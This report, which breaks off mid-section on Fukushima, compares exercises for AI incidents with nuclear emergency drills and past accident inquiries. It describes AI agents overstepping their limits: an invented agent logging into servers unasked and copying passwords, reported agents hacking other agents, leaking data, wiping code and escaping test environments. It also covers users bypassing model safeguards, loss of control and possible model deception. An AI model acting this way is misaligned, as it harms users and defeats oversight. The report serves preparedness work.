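# Emergency exercises for AI incidents, and whether technical assessments reach the officials who decide

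## What an emergency exercise is, and how a technical finding becomes a decision

An emergency exercise is a rehearsal of the response to an invented emergency, with stated objectives and an evaluation. Hospitals, airports and fire services hold them, and nuclear plants are legally required to hold them. Governments and AI companies have begun to hold them for AI incidents. These exercises can show whether a developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) notices a problem, judges it correctly and tells the government. They can also show whether what the engineers know reaches the official who has to act on it.

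### From the night shift to the minister

An invented case illustrates how long the path from a technical finding to a decision can be. At 2:10 a.m., an engineer at an AI developer sees that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software on its own, has logged into a logistics firm's servers without being asked to. The agent runs on a service with thousands of customers, including hospitals that use it to schedule their operating theatres. The engineer stops the run but finds from the logs that the agent had already copied a set of passwords. She cannot tell whether other copies of the agent now have them. By 8 a.m., a minister must decide whether to order the whole service shut down.

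Six groups of people stand between the engineer and the minister. Their powers vary by country, and those described below apply to this invented one.

| Who | What they know by eight o'clock | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the night shift | The raw logs: which account the agent used, which servers it reached, when it copied the passwords | To stop one run and wake the incident team |
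| The developer's incident team | A probable cause, and a rough count of the other agents that could hold the passwords | To cancel passwords and isolate machines |
| Company executives | A summary, the legal exposure, the list of large customers | To close the service themselves, and what to tell the government |
| Outside evaluators, who tested the model before its release | How the model behaved in tests; nothing of the night's logs unless the company shares them | Nothing; they advise |
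| A government technical institute | Whatever the company sent, read by staff able to challenge it | Nothing; it advises the agency |
| The responsible agency | Which hospitals and firms depend on the service, and what the law allows | To demand information and draft an order |
| The minister's advisers | The agency's paper, and everything else on the minister's desk that day | What goes into the two pages the minister reads |
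| The minister | Two pages and a ten-minute briefing | To order the shutdown, narrow it or wait |

The engineer has seen the logs and can stop one run. The minister can stop the service and has seen two pages.

### Five steps, and how each one fails

A technical assessment has to pass between them. In it, people with technical knowledge state what they think is happening, how sure they are, what may follow and which responses would work. A log file is not an assessment, and neither is a message that "an incident is under investigation". For an assessment to affect the decision, someone has to produce it and send it, and the decision-maker (the official or executive with authority to order the response) has to receive it, understand it and use it. Any of these five steps can fail even when the others work.

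1. *Produced.* The night shift takes the strange login for a fault in a test set-up and closes the ticket. Nobody hid anything, but no assessment exists. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of how the US government would cope with AI emergencies, imagine a harder version. Their evaluators watch a model that mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, and believe they could not tell if it were lying. The honest assessment there is "we do not know", which people are slow to write down.
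2. *Sent.* In the same scenario some employees fear that the new system threatens national security. They do not know whom they should contact, or when anyone would take them seriously.
3. *Received.* The developer writes to the technical institute's general mailbox at twenty to five. A duty officer opens the message at nine, an hour after the minister's decision. The company has a delivery receipt and believes that the government knows.
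4. *Understood.* The developer reports that the agent is "contained", and means that the run it noticed has stopped. The minister takes this to mean that the danger is over. The sentence was true and it arrived, yet the copied passwords have dropped out of the picture.
5. *Used.* The minister reads the assessment and grasps it. But the agency's lawyers drafted an order at six, working from a news report, and the meeting discusses only the wording of their draft.

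Officials use an assessment, in this sense, if they weigh it in the decision, even if they don't do what the engineers advise. Suppose the engineers recommend a shutdown and put the chance of further break-ins at one in ten. The minister understands the risk but refuses, because forty hospitals would have to cancel that morning's scheduled operations. All five steps have worked. The engineers may still turn out to be right, and they may have grounds to be angry, but they now disagree with the minister's judgement of harms and probabilities, and a better phone line would not resolve that. If the minister had left the service running because the message was unread in a mailbox, the public would have seen the same outcome, but a duty officer on the night shift would have fixed the problem.

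Wasil and colleagues' scenario includes a refusal of this kind inside a company. The safety team asks the leadership to slow or pause the company's research until oversight catches up. The leadership declines, arguing that a less cautious rival would otherwise build an equally dangerous system first. Readers may well think this decision disastrous, since the company later loses control of its model, but the leadership did hear the request before refusing it.

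Telling the cases apart requires knowing both what the decision-maker did and why. The reasons can be misleading. A minister who explains that "the company had contained it" appears to have overruled the engineers but in fact misunderstood them.

### Which incidents, and who sees them first

The invented case involving the agent is an example of one of the four kinds of incident that matter here: misuse at scale, an agent acting without authorisation, theft of a model, and loss of control. These kinds overlap, and an incident of one kind can turn into another.

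In misuse at scale, users intend harm and the model does what they ask. Wasil and colleagues give the example of people who bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on living with frequent AI accidents, adds extortion with fabricated images and help with ordinary hacking.

An AI agent can act without authorisation even when no user intends harm. Jackson collects news reports of agents that hacked other agents inside a firm, leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. Most of these incidents were small, but more serious ones followed in 2026, including some in which OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments.

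Stealing a model means stealing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can take back stolen weights, so they focus mostly on prevention for this scenario. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that the few private laboratories that build such models face threats from foreign states that a single company cannot handle.

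Loss of control is the gravest kind of incident, and its meaning is the least settled. Here it means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first separates the cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, because in the latter responders can only limit what the system can attack. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, use a wider definition, under which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The agent with the copied passwords might already count under their definition, but under the narrower one it counts only if the developer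 can no longer shut down the remaining copies at any ordinary cost. If a company and a ministry use the phrase in different senses, they will misjudge each other's alarm, which is another failure of the fourth step.

In most of these cases the developer has the best evidence, because it keeps the logs, can rerun the model to reproduce what happened, and employs the people who know how the model normally behaves. Wasil and colleagues note that researchers working on the most advanced systems are often among the first to see warning signs, and Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. In 2024, companies chose whether to give government testers access to models in internal use. In an open letter that year, which Wasil and colleagues quote, former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind complained that companies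 held a great deal of non-public information about risks and had only weak obligations to share it with governments.

California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules on reporting AI incidents, according to The Future Society, a group that works with officials on AI emergencies. The group objects that "reporting is not response", because no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a Chinese national emergency plan of February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than twenty industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked better sharing of threat and incident information as the second most important of the AI security priorities they considered.

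However, the developer doesn't see everything. An intelligence service may learn of a planned theft before the company does. Once someone runs a stolen or openly released model on their own computers, the developer sees little or nothing of what it does. In the invented case, the logistics firm also has its own logs, which might contain the answer that the engineer can't give.

### Types of exercise, and what each can reveal

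The usual vocabulary for exercises comes from emergency management. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets it out in a manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The programme was still running in June 2026, when a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited comments on its paperwork. The players are the people whose response is being tested. A controller runs the scenario and gives the players injects, which are pieces of scenario information that arrive at set moments. An evaluator records and judges what the players do, without taking part. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what must be corrected. FEMA pairs this report with a plan that gives each correction an owner and a date.

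In an exercise built on the invented case, the first inject would be a log extract that appears on the engineer's screen at ten past two. The controller's script would list the expected response, a call to the incident team. If the engineer doesn't call, FEMA's manual lets a controller prompt them to keep the exercise moving. The evaluator then has to record the prompt, or the after-action report will wrongly show that the engineer made the call unprompted.

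A drill is an exercise in a single task. For example, night-shift staff might have to find the notification form, fill it in and send it to the right government address within an hour. The evaluator can measure the result against a fixed standard, and the organisers can easily repeat the drill until it goes well. The drill does not test whether the content of the form was right or whether anyone in government read it.

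In a tabletop exercise, the players sit together and say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes a basic form, in which the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems, from a more advanced one, in which messages change the situation during play. *Exercise Types*, a planning table from the hospital system Yale New Haven Health, lists four to eight hours for a tabletop exercise, which is short enough for senior people to attend. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that RAND Europe ran in 2026, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members.

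A tabletop exercise is useful for learning what people believe they would do. It may show within half an hour that the agency expects the company to close the service while the company is waiting for an order. But the facilitator usually describes the technical situation to everyone at once, in clear language and in a quiet room, which completes the first three of the five steps for the players. A player who says "I would ring the institute" shows that she knows of it, but the exercise doesn't test whether anyone there would answer at 4:40 in the morning. OpenAI's public description of its own exercises fits this type. A spokesperson told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", in a statement that Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed in October 2026. The company may do more than this statement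 describes.

In a functional exercise, people do their own jobs in real time while controllers simulate the movement of staff and equipment. Controllers also play any absent organisation by sending messages in its name. In a flood exercise, the simulated part is mostly boats and ambulances. Responding to an AI incident involves moving little equipment, so it matters more which organisations the controllers play. If a controller stands in for the ministry, a developer can test its incident team, its executives and the drafting of its assessment, but it won't learn how the ministry handles a message. The computer industry's habits make this gap likely. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, written by Grance, Nolan and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, concentrates on tabletop and functional exercises as single organisations use them, according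 to the extract in Jamk's *What is a cyber exercise*.

In a full-scale exercise, people carry out their real duties in real time over their real channels, without affecting the public or live systems. The engineer on shift receives the log extract and calls the number she would use in a real incident. If the institute's duty officer is asleep, the assessment waits, and the evaluator records the delay. Only this type of exercise can follow an assessment through all five steps, from the first log line to the minister, with the people who actually hold each post. It also takes the most staff and planning, and FEMA advises building up to it through smaller exercises, such as a series of drills that prepares several organisations to work together.

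Even so, a full-scale exercise cannot fully test the decision itself. The players know that no hospital will have to cancel operations and no company will lose revenue, so a minister may order a shutdown far more readily than in a real emergency. The evaluator can record whether the assessment arrived and whether the minister could explain it, but how the minister would weigh it against disruption to forty real hospitals remains partly a guess.

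## How nuclear plants and their authorities are drilled

At a nuclear plant in the United States, technical findings reach decision-makers through fixed steps, the first of which have time limits measured in minutes. These rules grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The main federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.47, sets sixteen planning standards for emergency plans, and a companion text, Appendix E, adds detailed requirements. The standards apply to the company that runs the plant and to the state, county and tribal authorities around it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find reasonable assurance that both the company and these authorities can and will protect the public. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual its inspectors use to grade faults in a plant's preparations, shows which standards the regulator watches most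 closely.

### From a meter reading to an evacuation order

A nuclear plant's emergency plan sets thresholds in advance, called emergency action levels, for readings such as the radiation inside the reactor building. When a reading crosses one of these thresholds, the crew must declare one of four emergency classes, which are graded alarm levels that set off planned actions.

| Class | Condition of the plant | What typically follows |
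|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | Safety may have declined; nobody expects a release that needs an outside response | The authorities learn of it |
| Alert | An actual or possible substantial loss of safety | Extra emergency staff come in |
| Site area emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public | Emergency centres work at full strength; some localities evacuate schools as a precaution |
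| General emergency | Severe core damage, under way or imminent, and containment may fail | The plant recommends action to protect the population |

Some of the thresholds can be met without a leak. For example, a plant that cannot shut down within the time its operating rules allow may have to declare an unusual event.

Once the control room has the indications, the crew has fifteen minutes to classify the event. Appendix E forbids plants to treat this time as a grace period for repairing the fault to avoid a declaration. Operators may check an alarm, but a procedure that let them wait indefinitely to confirm a fire alarm could lead to an NRC finding against the plant. Once the crew knows the class, it must declare it promptly. The plant then has fifteen minutes to notify state and local authorities. If the reading at 3:00 indicates a general emergency, the county's duty officer should know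 by about 3:30. Federal rules give the plant up to an hour after the declaration to inform the NRC, so the officials who can order an evacuation normally hear before the regulator does.

When a plant declares a general emergency, it also sends public authorities a protective action recommendation, which is its advice on what the population should do. The advice may be to evacuate, to stay indoors or, in places that stock them, to take potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid. There is no time for long calculations in the first minutes, so the plant can start from a default. One default covers a keyhole-shaped area, made up of everything within two miles of the reactor and a wedge of land extending five miles downwind. Meanwhile, other staff do a dose assessment, in which they use radiation monitor readings, the weather and the state of the fuel to estimate how much radiation will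 reach people outside the fence. They revise the recommendation as the estimate becomes more certain. No regulation sets a deadline for these revisions, but the NRC expects them as soon as possible.

State and local officials then decide how to respond. The plant cannot order anyone to evacuate, but it supplies much of the information the officials use, including estimates, prepared in advance, of how long an evacuation would take. The planning standard on classification requires state and local plans to rely on the plant's information for their minimum first response. In some places an emergency class triggers an action automatically, so officials have no decision to make in the first minutes.

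This reliance means a false alarm can do harm, and the NRC penalises those too. It grades inspection findings by colour, from Green for the least serious through White and Yellow to Red. If a plant declares too high a class in a real event and officials evacuate the public as a result, the finding can be Yellow, because the evacuation exposes people to health risks without sparing them any radiation. The NRC encourages caution when the situation is unclear, but it does not accept "declare the worst to be safe" as a general policy. Inspectors would generally not issue a finding for a late declaration in a real event if the crew was busy with work needed to protect the public and the delay did not prevent the authorities from acting in time.

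### The standards that carry an assessment to officials

The NRC ranks four of the sixteen standards as risk-significant: classification, notification, dose assessment and protective actions for the public. It says this is because they have more effect than the others on whether timely and accurate recommendations reach the authorities. The grades in the manual follow the same reasoning.

| Standard | What the plant must be able to do | Fault that can bring a Yellow finding | Lesser fault, usually White |
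|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Put an event in the right class within fifteen minutes | A faulty threshold means that some general emergency would go undeclared | Other indications would still lead to the declaration, but late |
| Notification | Tell state and local authorities within fifteen minutes of declaring | The process can reach none of them in time | It reaches some but not all |
| Dose assessment | Estimate the release and its effect outside the plant | For more than a day, the plant has no working method at all, backups included | For more than three days, field teams cannot measure dose rates, and nothing makes up for it |
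| Protective actions | Recommend evacuation or shelter in time | A necessary recommendation would miss areas within five miles | It would miss areas between five and ten miles away |

The manual also treats the standards on staffing and emergency facilities as risk-significant for grading, because the other four cannot work without staff and facilities. Public information, medical support, responder training and the exercise programme itself rank lower. "Risk" here means only the risk to the public from a release, and the NRC cautions that the label does not make the remaining standards less important to an emergency plan.

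Communication systems also fall outside the four standards, which seems odd given how much the regime emphasizes getting messages through. A plant can lose every channel between its emergency staff and the authorities for more than a day, without a substitute, and receive no more than a Green finding under the communications standard. But inspectors assess a fault under every standard it affects, so if the failure also prevents the plant from notifying the authorities within fifteen minutes, it can receive a more serious finding under the notification standard.

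Of the five steps, classification and dose assessment cover producing the technical assessment, and notification covers sending and receiving it. The other two steps, officials understanding the message and using it, depend on people the NRC does not inspect.

### The exercise every two years

Each plant holds an exercise in front of federal evaluators every two years. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the procedure for judging it, took effect on 1 July 2026 and allots 80 to 85 hours for inspection. The control room crew works in a simulator, because the exercise must not disturb the real reactor, and a technical support centre advises them. Another centre briefs and dispatches repair teams, who collect their equipment, go to the right location and act out the repair. The emergency operations facility usually takes over the recommendations and the contact with the authorities.

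The NRC evaluates the plant, and FEMA evaluates the state and local bodies. FEMA's evaluators use a list of capability targets, each with critical tasks that they must see performed. Each agency tells the other what it notices in the other's area, and the NRC accepts FEMA's findings unless it has information to the contrary. The NRC then uses FEMA's conclusion on whether the plans for outside the plant would work in its overall judgement.

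This division leaves a gap where the plant passes its assessment to the authorities. Plants occasionally run the onsite and offsite parts of the exercise at different times, and the plant's own employees may then play the county and the state by telephone. Inspectors check that the crew chose the right emergency class, completed the form and made the call, but under the procedure they need not evaluate how the authorities use the notification. FEMA assesses the officials separately. Both parts can therefore pass without any evaluator having watched these officials act on an assessment from this plant.

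A joint exercise tests more of the connection between the plant and the authorities. The emergency operations facility must be able to brief the authorities on the event and its likely course, and inspectors check whether plant staff give the responders working beside them the information they need to make decisions. Even then, the plant passes the fifteen-minute test if the authorities receive at least the name of the emergency class, so a county could be told of a "general emergency" on time without learning anything about the engineers' doubts.

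Organisers and inspectors try to keep the scenario secret from the players, who may have only the information they have obtained themselves, for instance by reading an instrument or sending a team to look. The NRC tells its inspectors not to leave scenario papers where players might see them, and not to wait where a decision is due, since their presence would warn the players. Inspectors also check whether controllers give hints, because a hint can hide a weakness that would have mattered in a real emergency. An apparent success that followed a hint may be recorded as a failure for the plant.

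After an exercise, the plant must critique its own performance before it hears from the inspectors. The inspectors keep the weaknesses they observed confidential until the plant's senior managers have seen the draft conclusions, even where the two sides plainly agree. The two sides then compare lists. A weak performance counts against the plant as a deficiency only if the plant failed to find and record it. For example, if a crew sends a late notification in a full-scale exercise and the plant's critique omits it, the plant can receive a White finding for the critique. This gives managers a reason to record failures they would otherwise prefer to leave out.

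The critique must also identify right answers that players reached for the wrong reasons. In one of the NRC's examples, the crew declares the emergency class that the script anticipated, but bases the decision on wrong information. In another, the recommendation matches the script even though the dose calculation assumed a filter that was not available. Both count as weaknesses because the same errors would have led to wrong advice in a slightly different accident. By contrast, a mistake that a colleague catches and corrects during the exercise counts in the organisation's favour.

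Plants typically correct a weakness in a risk-significant standard within 90 days and in any other planning standard within 180. The NRC calls these flexible guidelines, since an analysis of causes alone can take 60 days or more. It can require a remedial exercise if the staff performed too poorly to show that they have kept their skills, if the scenario was too easy to test those skills, or if many players had recently rehearsed largely the same scenario. If the NRC finds that it no longer has reasonable assurance, its rules give the plant four months to fix the problems before the Commission decides whether to shut the reactor down.

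### How the 90% score works

An exercise every two years shows one team on one day. For the time in between, plants report performance indicators each quarter. They count according to an industry manual, NEI 99-02, now in its eighth revision. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in force since January 2025, gives the formulas and the reasoning behind them. The main one, the drill and exercise performance indicator, covers the previous eight quarters:

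score = (timely and accurate classifications, notifications and recommendations ÷ all opportunities to make them) × 100

The indicator counts real emergencies as well as drills and exercises. A typical full-scale drill offers eight opportunities: three classifications, three notifications, one recommendation and the notification of that recommendation. Below 90%, the indicator turns White and the NRC increases its oversight. Below 70%, it turns Yellow. The NRC set no Red band because it saw no way to derive from such a score the point at which a plant must shut down.

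Suppose a plant had 60 opportunities in the eight quarters and handled 56 of them correctly. Its score is 56/60, or 93.3%, and the indicator is Green. In its next exercise, the plant handles only five of ten opportunities correctly. If no older results drop out of the window, the score falls to 61/70, or 87.1%, and the indicator turns White. The plant then needs 20 successes in a row to return to 90% (81/90). A training session for one shift usually gives two opportunities, so this would take about ten sessions.

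One bad exercise lowers the success rate less at a plant that practises twice as much. If the plant starts with 112 successes in 120 opportunities, the same 93.3%, the same bad exercise takes it to 117 of 130, exactly 90.0%, and it stays Green.

When the NRC designed the indicator, some of its staff worried that plants would schedule extra drills to lift a falling score. They discussed capping the number of opportunities that count, but decided against it because no regulation obliges a plant to drill more when its performance declines, but the indicator gives it a reason to. This argument is sensible if the extra drills are as hard as the exercise that went wrong, but easier drills would let the score recover faster than the responders' skill.

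A more serious problem is that the indicator combines three tasks in one figure, which can hide failure at one of them. The NRC first planned separate indicators for classifications, notifications and recommendations, but dropped the idea because a plant would have too few opportunities to measure each task separately. It expected a one-reactor site to have about 60 opportunities a year: 25 classifications, 25 notifications, five recommendations and five notifications of recommendations. On those numbers, a plant that got every recommendation wrong and everything else right would score 55 of 60, or 91.7%, and remain Green, although inspectors would probably notice the failure in the exercises and critiques.

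The 90% threshold rests on a rough calculation. NRC staff went through inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997 and estimated 1,410 opportunities with 51 failures, a success rate of about 96%. They assumed that inspectors would have reported any significant problem, so they counted an opportunity as a success unless a report indicated otherwise. They used the square root of the average success rate, which they put at 9.7, as the standard deviation. Subtracting it gave 87%, which they rounded up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. By the usual formula for repeated independent trials, a plant with a true success rate of 96% and 120 opportunities would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely take it below 92%. Failures do cluster in bad exercises, which widens the spread, but a plant at 91% has probably fallen well below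 the 1990s average without triggering any extra oversight. The experts from the NRC, the states and the industry who agreed on 90% considered it a high standard that still left plants room to correct themselves.

There is some evidence that the score tracks real differences between plants. When the NRC applied it to data from 70 plants, those with low scores were generally already known for declining emergency preparedness. However, inspectors' opinions may have shaped both the data and the plants' reputations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent.

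For a second indicator, plants report the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the previous eight quarters, with limits at 80% and 60%. The NRC observed that without this indicator, a plant could send the same small team to every exercise and coach it through "numerous 'dress rehearsals'" before anyone counted the result. The NRC had no historical data on which to base the limits, and some of its own inspectors thought 80% too lenient to mean much.

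The third indicator changed in January 2025. It used to measure how reliably the sirens around a plant worked in tests, but fewer plants have sirens to report on as authorities move to a national system that sends alerts by other means. The new indicator counts the times when an emergency centre or necessary equipment was out of action for more than 168 hours (one week), so that the plant could not perform a risk-significant function and had no substitute. One such case in a quarter turns the indicator White, and three turn it Yellow.

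### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The manuals for grading findings and judging exercises took effect in May and July 2026, but the sixteen standards remain in place. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a larger change, a broad revision of its reactor rules. The document is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). It would let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which a 2023 rule already offers to small modular reactors and other new designs. Under this approach, a plant has more freedom in how it achieves the required result, but has to demonstrate that it can. The proposal would also let the emergency planning zone, the mapped area for which authorities prepare protective actions, vary with the plant's design.

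The NRC is revising its rules under Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which gave it eighteen months to issue final versions. The proposal was apparently not final in October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor rule completed under the order. The effect on exercises will depend largely on whether the final text keeps common measures of timeliness, because a single score is less useful for comparing plants that demonstrate different things in different ways.

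Two smaller changes concern how often emergency plans are reviewed and who reviews them. In September 2025 the NRC updated its guidance on alert systems and emergency plan reviews, and plants may now be able to hold those reviews every 24 months, according to a short summary, PolicyRisk's *NRC Mandates Biannual Emergency Prep for U.S. Nuclear Reactors* (2025). In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that narrows the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the notice lists emergency preparedness outside the plant among the subjects the committee does not review. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments.

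### Notification across borders

When a radioactive release crosses a border, officials in another country need the assessment. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was adopted in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. It obliges a state to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the countries that an accident may affect, and to give them the information they need to limit the harm. The treaty requires this "forthwith" but sets no limit in minutes.

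The IAEA rehearses these duties in its ConvEx exercises. ConvEx-1, the simplest level, checks whether the national contact points answer. In ConvEx-2, participants practise particular tasks, such as filling in the reporting forms or asking for assistance. ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise, held every three to five years around an invented accident in a host country. A test like ConvEx-1 would have required only a message sent at night, and it would have found the fault in the invented AI case, where the developer's message sat unread in a general mailbox.

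### Predictable scenarios and a neglected aftermath

If every scenario escalates step by step to a large release, players learn to expect the next alarm. In a real accident, they may start preparing an evacuation that the instrument readings do not justify, because exercises always end with one. The NRC accepted this criticism in 2011, when it amended Appendix E to require scenarios that do not condition players to anticipate events. Plants must now vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle, which includes an attack on the plant, an accident that quickly reaches the higher emergency classes, and an accident with little or no release. The secrecy rules and the remedial exercise for reused scenarios are also meant to keep players from anticipating events.

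These measures deal better with the scenario than with the arrangements for the exercise, because participants agree in advance which facilities will take part and how far each organisation will play. For exercises that simulate an attack, the NRC may accept staff and equipment already in position before play begins, particularly if the authorities plan to work that way. Drill programmes include unannounced drills, which test whether people come when called without warning, but the large exercise does not depend on surprise. It is a better test of how a prepared organisation works together than of how quickly it mobilises.

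The exercises also concentrate on the first hours. Recovery has its own planning standard, but a plant that has not exercised its recovery process in eight years commits only a minor deficiency, and no fault in recovery planning can be rated above Green. The NRC explains that recovery is not an emergency activity. This is a fair reason to give the first hours priority, since officials cannot make up for a missed evacuation, while they can take weeks to decide whether to let people return. But the later decision also depends on a technical assessment, often an uncertain one, and by then residents are impatient and engineers are tired. Because the authorities rarely drill this decision, they are less practised at making it, though it may affect people for years.

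### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Several groups have proposed graded alarm levels for AI incidents, and the nuclear classes show how such levels can help. The night-shift engineer in the invented AI case must decide for herself whether the copied passwords are serious enough to wake anyone. With a threshold written beforehand, such as "an agent has used an account outside its authorised environment", she would only have to recognise that the agent has crossed it. Reactor operators have such thresholds, which protect them against their own doubts and against managers who would rather wait.

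Time limits also suit AI exercises, though not necessarily the fifteen minutes used in nuclear drills. Separate limits for judging an event and for reporting it let an evaluator see which step went wrong. The rule against waiting for certainty may matter even more for AI, where investigating logs could take days. Sending the alarm level first and the details afterwards may matter more too, provided that someone also tests whether the details arrive.

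AI developers could also use outside evaluators and the self-critique. A developer could list its own failures before the independent evaluators disclose the ones they found, and answer for any it missed. The evaluators would have to know the work. The NRC prefers control room evaluators who have examined reactor operators or served as resident inspectors. The AI equivalent is someone who can read an agent's logs and see what the developer's team overlooked.

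The case for exercises also does not depend on forecasting how likely a catastrophe is. The NRC does not weigh the probability of an accident when it grades a fault in emergency preparations. It argues that once a plant activates its plan, the event has happened and the probability is one. People who disagree widely about the chance of an AI disaster could accept the same reasoning, although they would still disagree about how much to spend.

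The comparison with AI incidents is weaker for dose assessment. Radiation is measurable and spreads by known physics, and a field team can check the estimate. No instrument shows how many copies of an agent hold a stolen password, or what they will do with it. An AI alarm level will therefore often rest on judgement, which the NRC counts as a weakness in a nuclear crew when an explicit threshold applies. Evaluators of an AI exercise will seldom have a correct number to compare with the team's conclusion, so they would need to look more closely at how the team reached it and how it expressed its doubts.

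A reactor also stays in one place, so its emergency plan lists the authorities to call, a map shows who lives within ten miles, and the evacuation estimates are based on local roads. An AI service may have users in dozens of countries, and the hospitals that depend on it may change from month to month. A developer could replace part of the map with a current list of critical customers and the agency responsible for each, but no such list exists for a stolen model running on someone else's computers.

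An AI agent with access to the company's messages might react to the emergency response, whereas reactor physics stays the same whatever the plan. Nuclear exercises that simulate an attack come closer to this situation, because they rehearse for an opponent who may keep staff from moving around the site. They also send plant staff to work beside the police and other responders at a joint command post. Developers planning for theft or loss of control could learn more from these exercises than from standard accident exercises.

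The largest difference is legal. A nuclear plant's operator takes part in exercises because it cannot run the plant without a licence, and the NRC can order another exercise or, ultimately, a shutdown. An AI developer in the United States needs no federal licence to train or run a model. It can invite evaluators, accept their findings and promise to fix the problems within 90 days, but it can also decline the next exercise after a bad result unless a law or contract requires it to take part.

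## How technical assessments were lost or distorted in past emergencies

Official inquiries have reconstructed, sometimes to the minute, what the engineers knew, whom they told and what the people in charge decided in three emergencies: the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Investigators know the outcome, so the warnings look clearer to them than they did at the time. Governments also seldom hold inquiries into warnings that arrived and worked. The three cases can therefore show how each of the five steps fails, but not how often.

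### Three Mile Island: wrong advice that arrived quickly

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of Three Mile Island's second reactor opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the crew took this to mean it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Readings from other instruments led the crew to wrongly believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency water supply.

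The Kemeny Commission, appointed by President Carter to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, found that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had already recognised the danger. In September 1977 a valve had stuck open in the same way at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then wrote to colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions. The company had still not passed his warning on to the plants' operators when the accident began more than a year later.

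On the first morning of the Three Mile Island accident, technicians measured temperatures above 2,000°F (about 1,100°C) in parts of the core. Their supervisor distrusted the readings because other sensors gave implausibly low ones. In the early afternoon, hydrogen burned inside the reactor building and the recorded pressure jumped, but people in the control room attributed the jump to an instrument or electrical fault. Plant staff had evidence of a badly damaged core on the first day, but nobody turned it into an assessment, so state officials had only the company's reassurances to pass on.

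Two days later, officials received an assessment that was far too alarming. Early on Friday, 30 March, the crew transferred gas out of a tank, knowing that some radioactivity would escape. At about 8 a.m. a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant's ventilation stack. The reading was correct, but radiation at ground level outside the fence was far lower. At the NRC's headquarters in Maryland, a staff member had just estimated the dose outside the plant from a mistaken report about a different set of tanks, and by coincidence he also got 1,200 millirem an hour. When the helicopter reading reached headquarters moments later, senior officials took it as confirmation of his estimate.

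Shortly after nine, the NRC advised Pennsylvania's emergency management agency to evacuate people within ten miles of the plant. The agency told Dauphin County to expect an order within minutes, and the county's emergency director warned the public by radio that one might come. Specialists at the state's radiation bureau had been in touch with the plant and thought an evacuation was unnecessary. The telephone lines were jammed, so they went in person to say so. Governor Richard Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who told him that no evacuation was needed. Thornburgh asked people within ten miles to stay indoors, and around midday he advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Hendrie compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

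The failure that Friday came in the first step, when the NRC produced its advice without checking where the helicopter had taken its reading. The next three steps worked well: the advice went out, arrived and was easy to understand. An evaluator who timed only the messages would have rated the NRC well. The governor avoided an unnecessary evacuation because he questioned the advice and because people closer to the instruments had a second way to reach him.

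### Fukushima: forecasts that did not reach the prime minister

In 2011, Japan's plan for a nuclear accident depended heavily on an off-site centre about five kilometres from the plant. Officials from the ministries, the prefecture and the towns were to meet the operator's staff there and work out protective measures. One computer system would use plant data to estimate the release of radioactive material. Another, called SPEEDI, would combine that estimate with weather and terrain data to forecast where the material would go.

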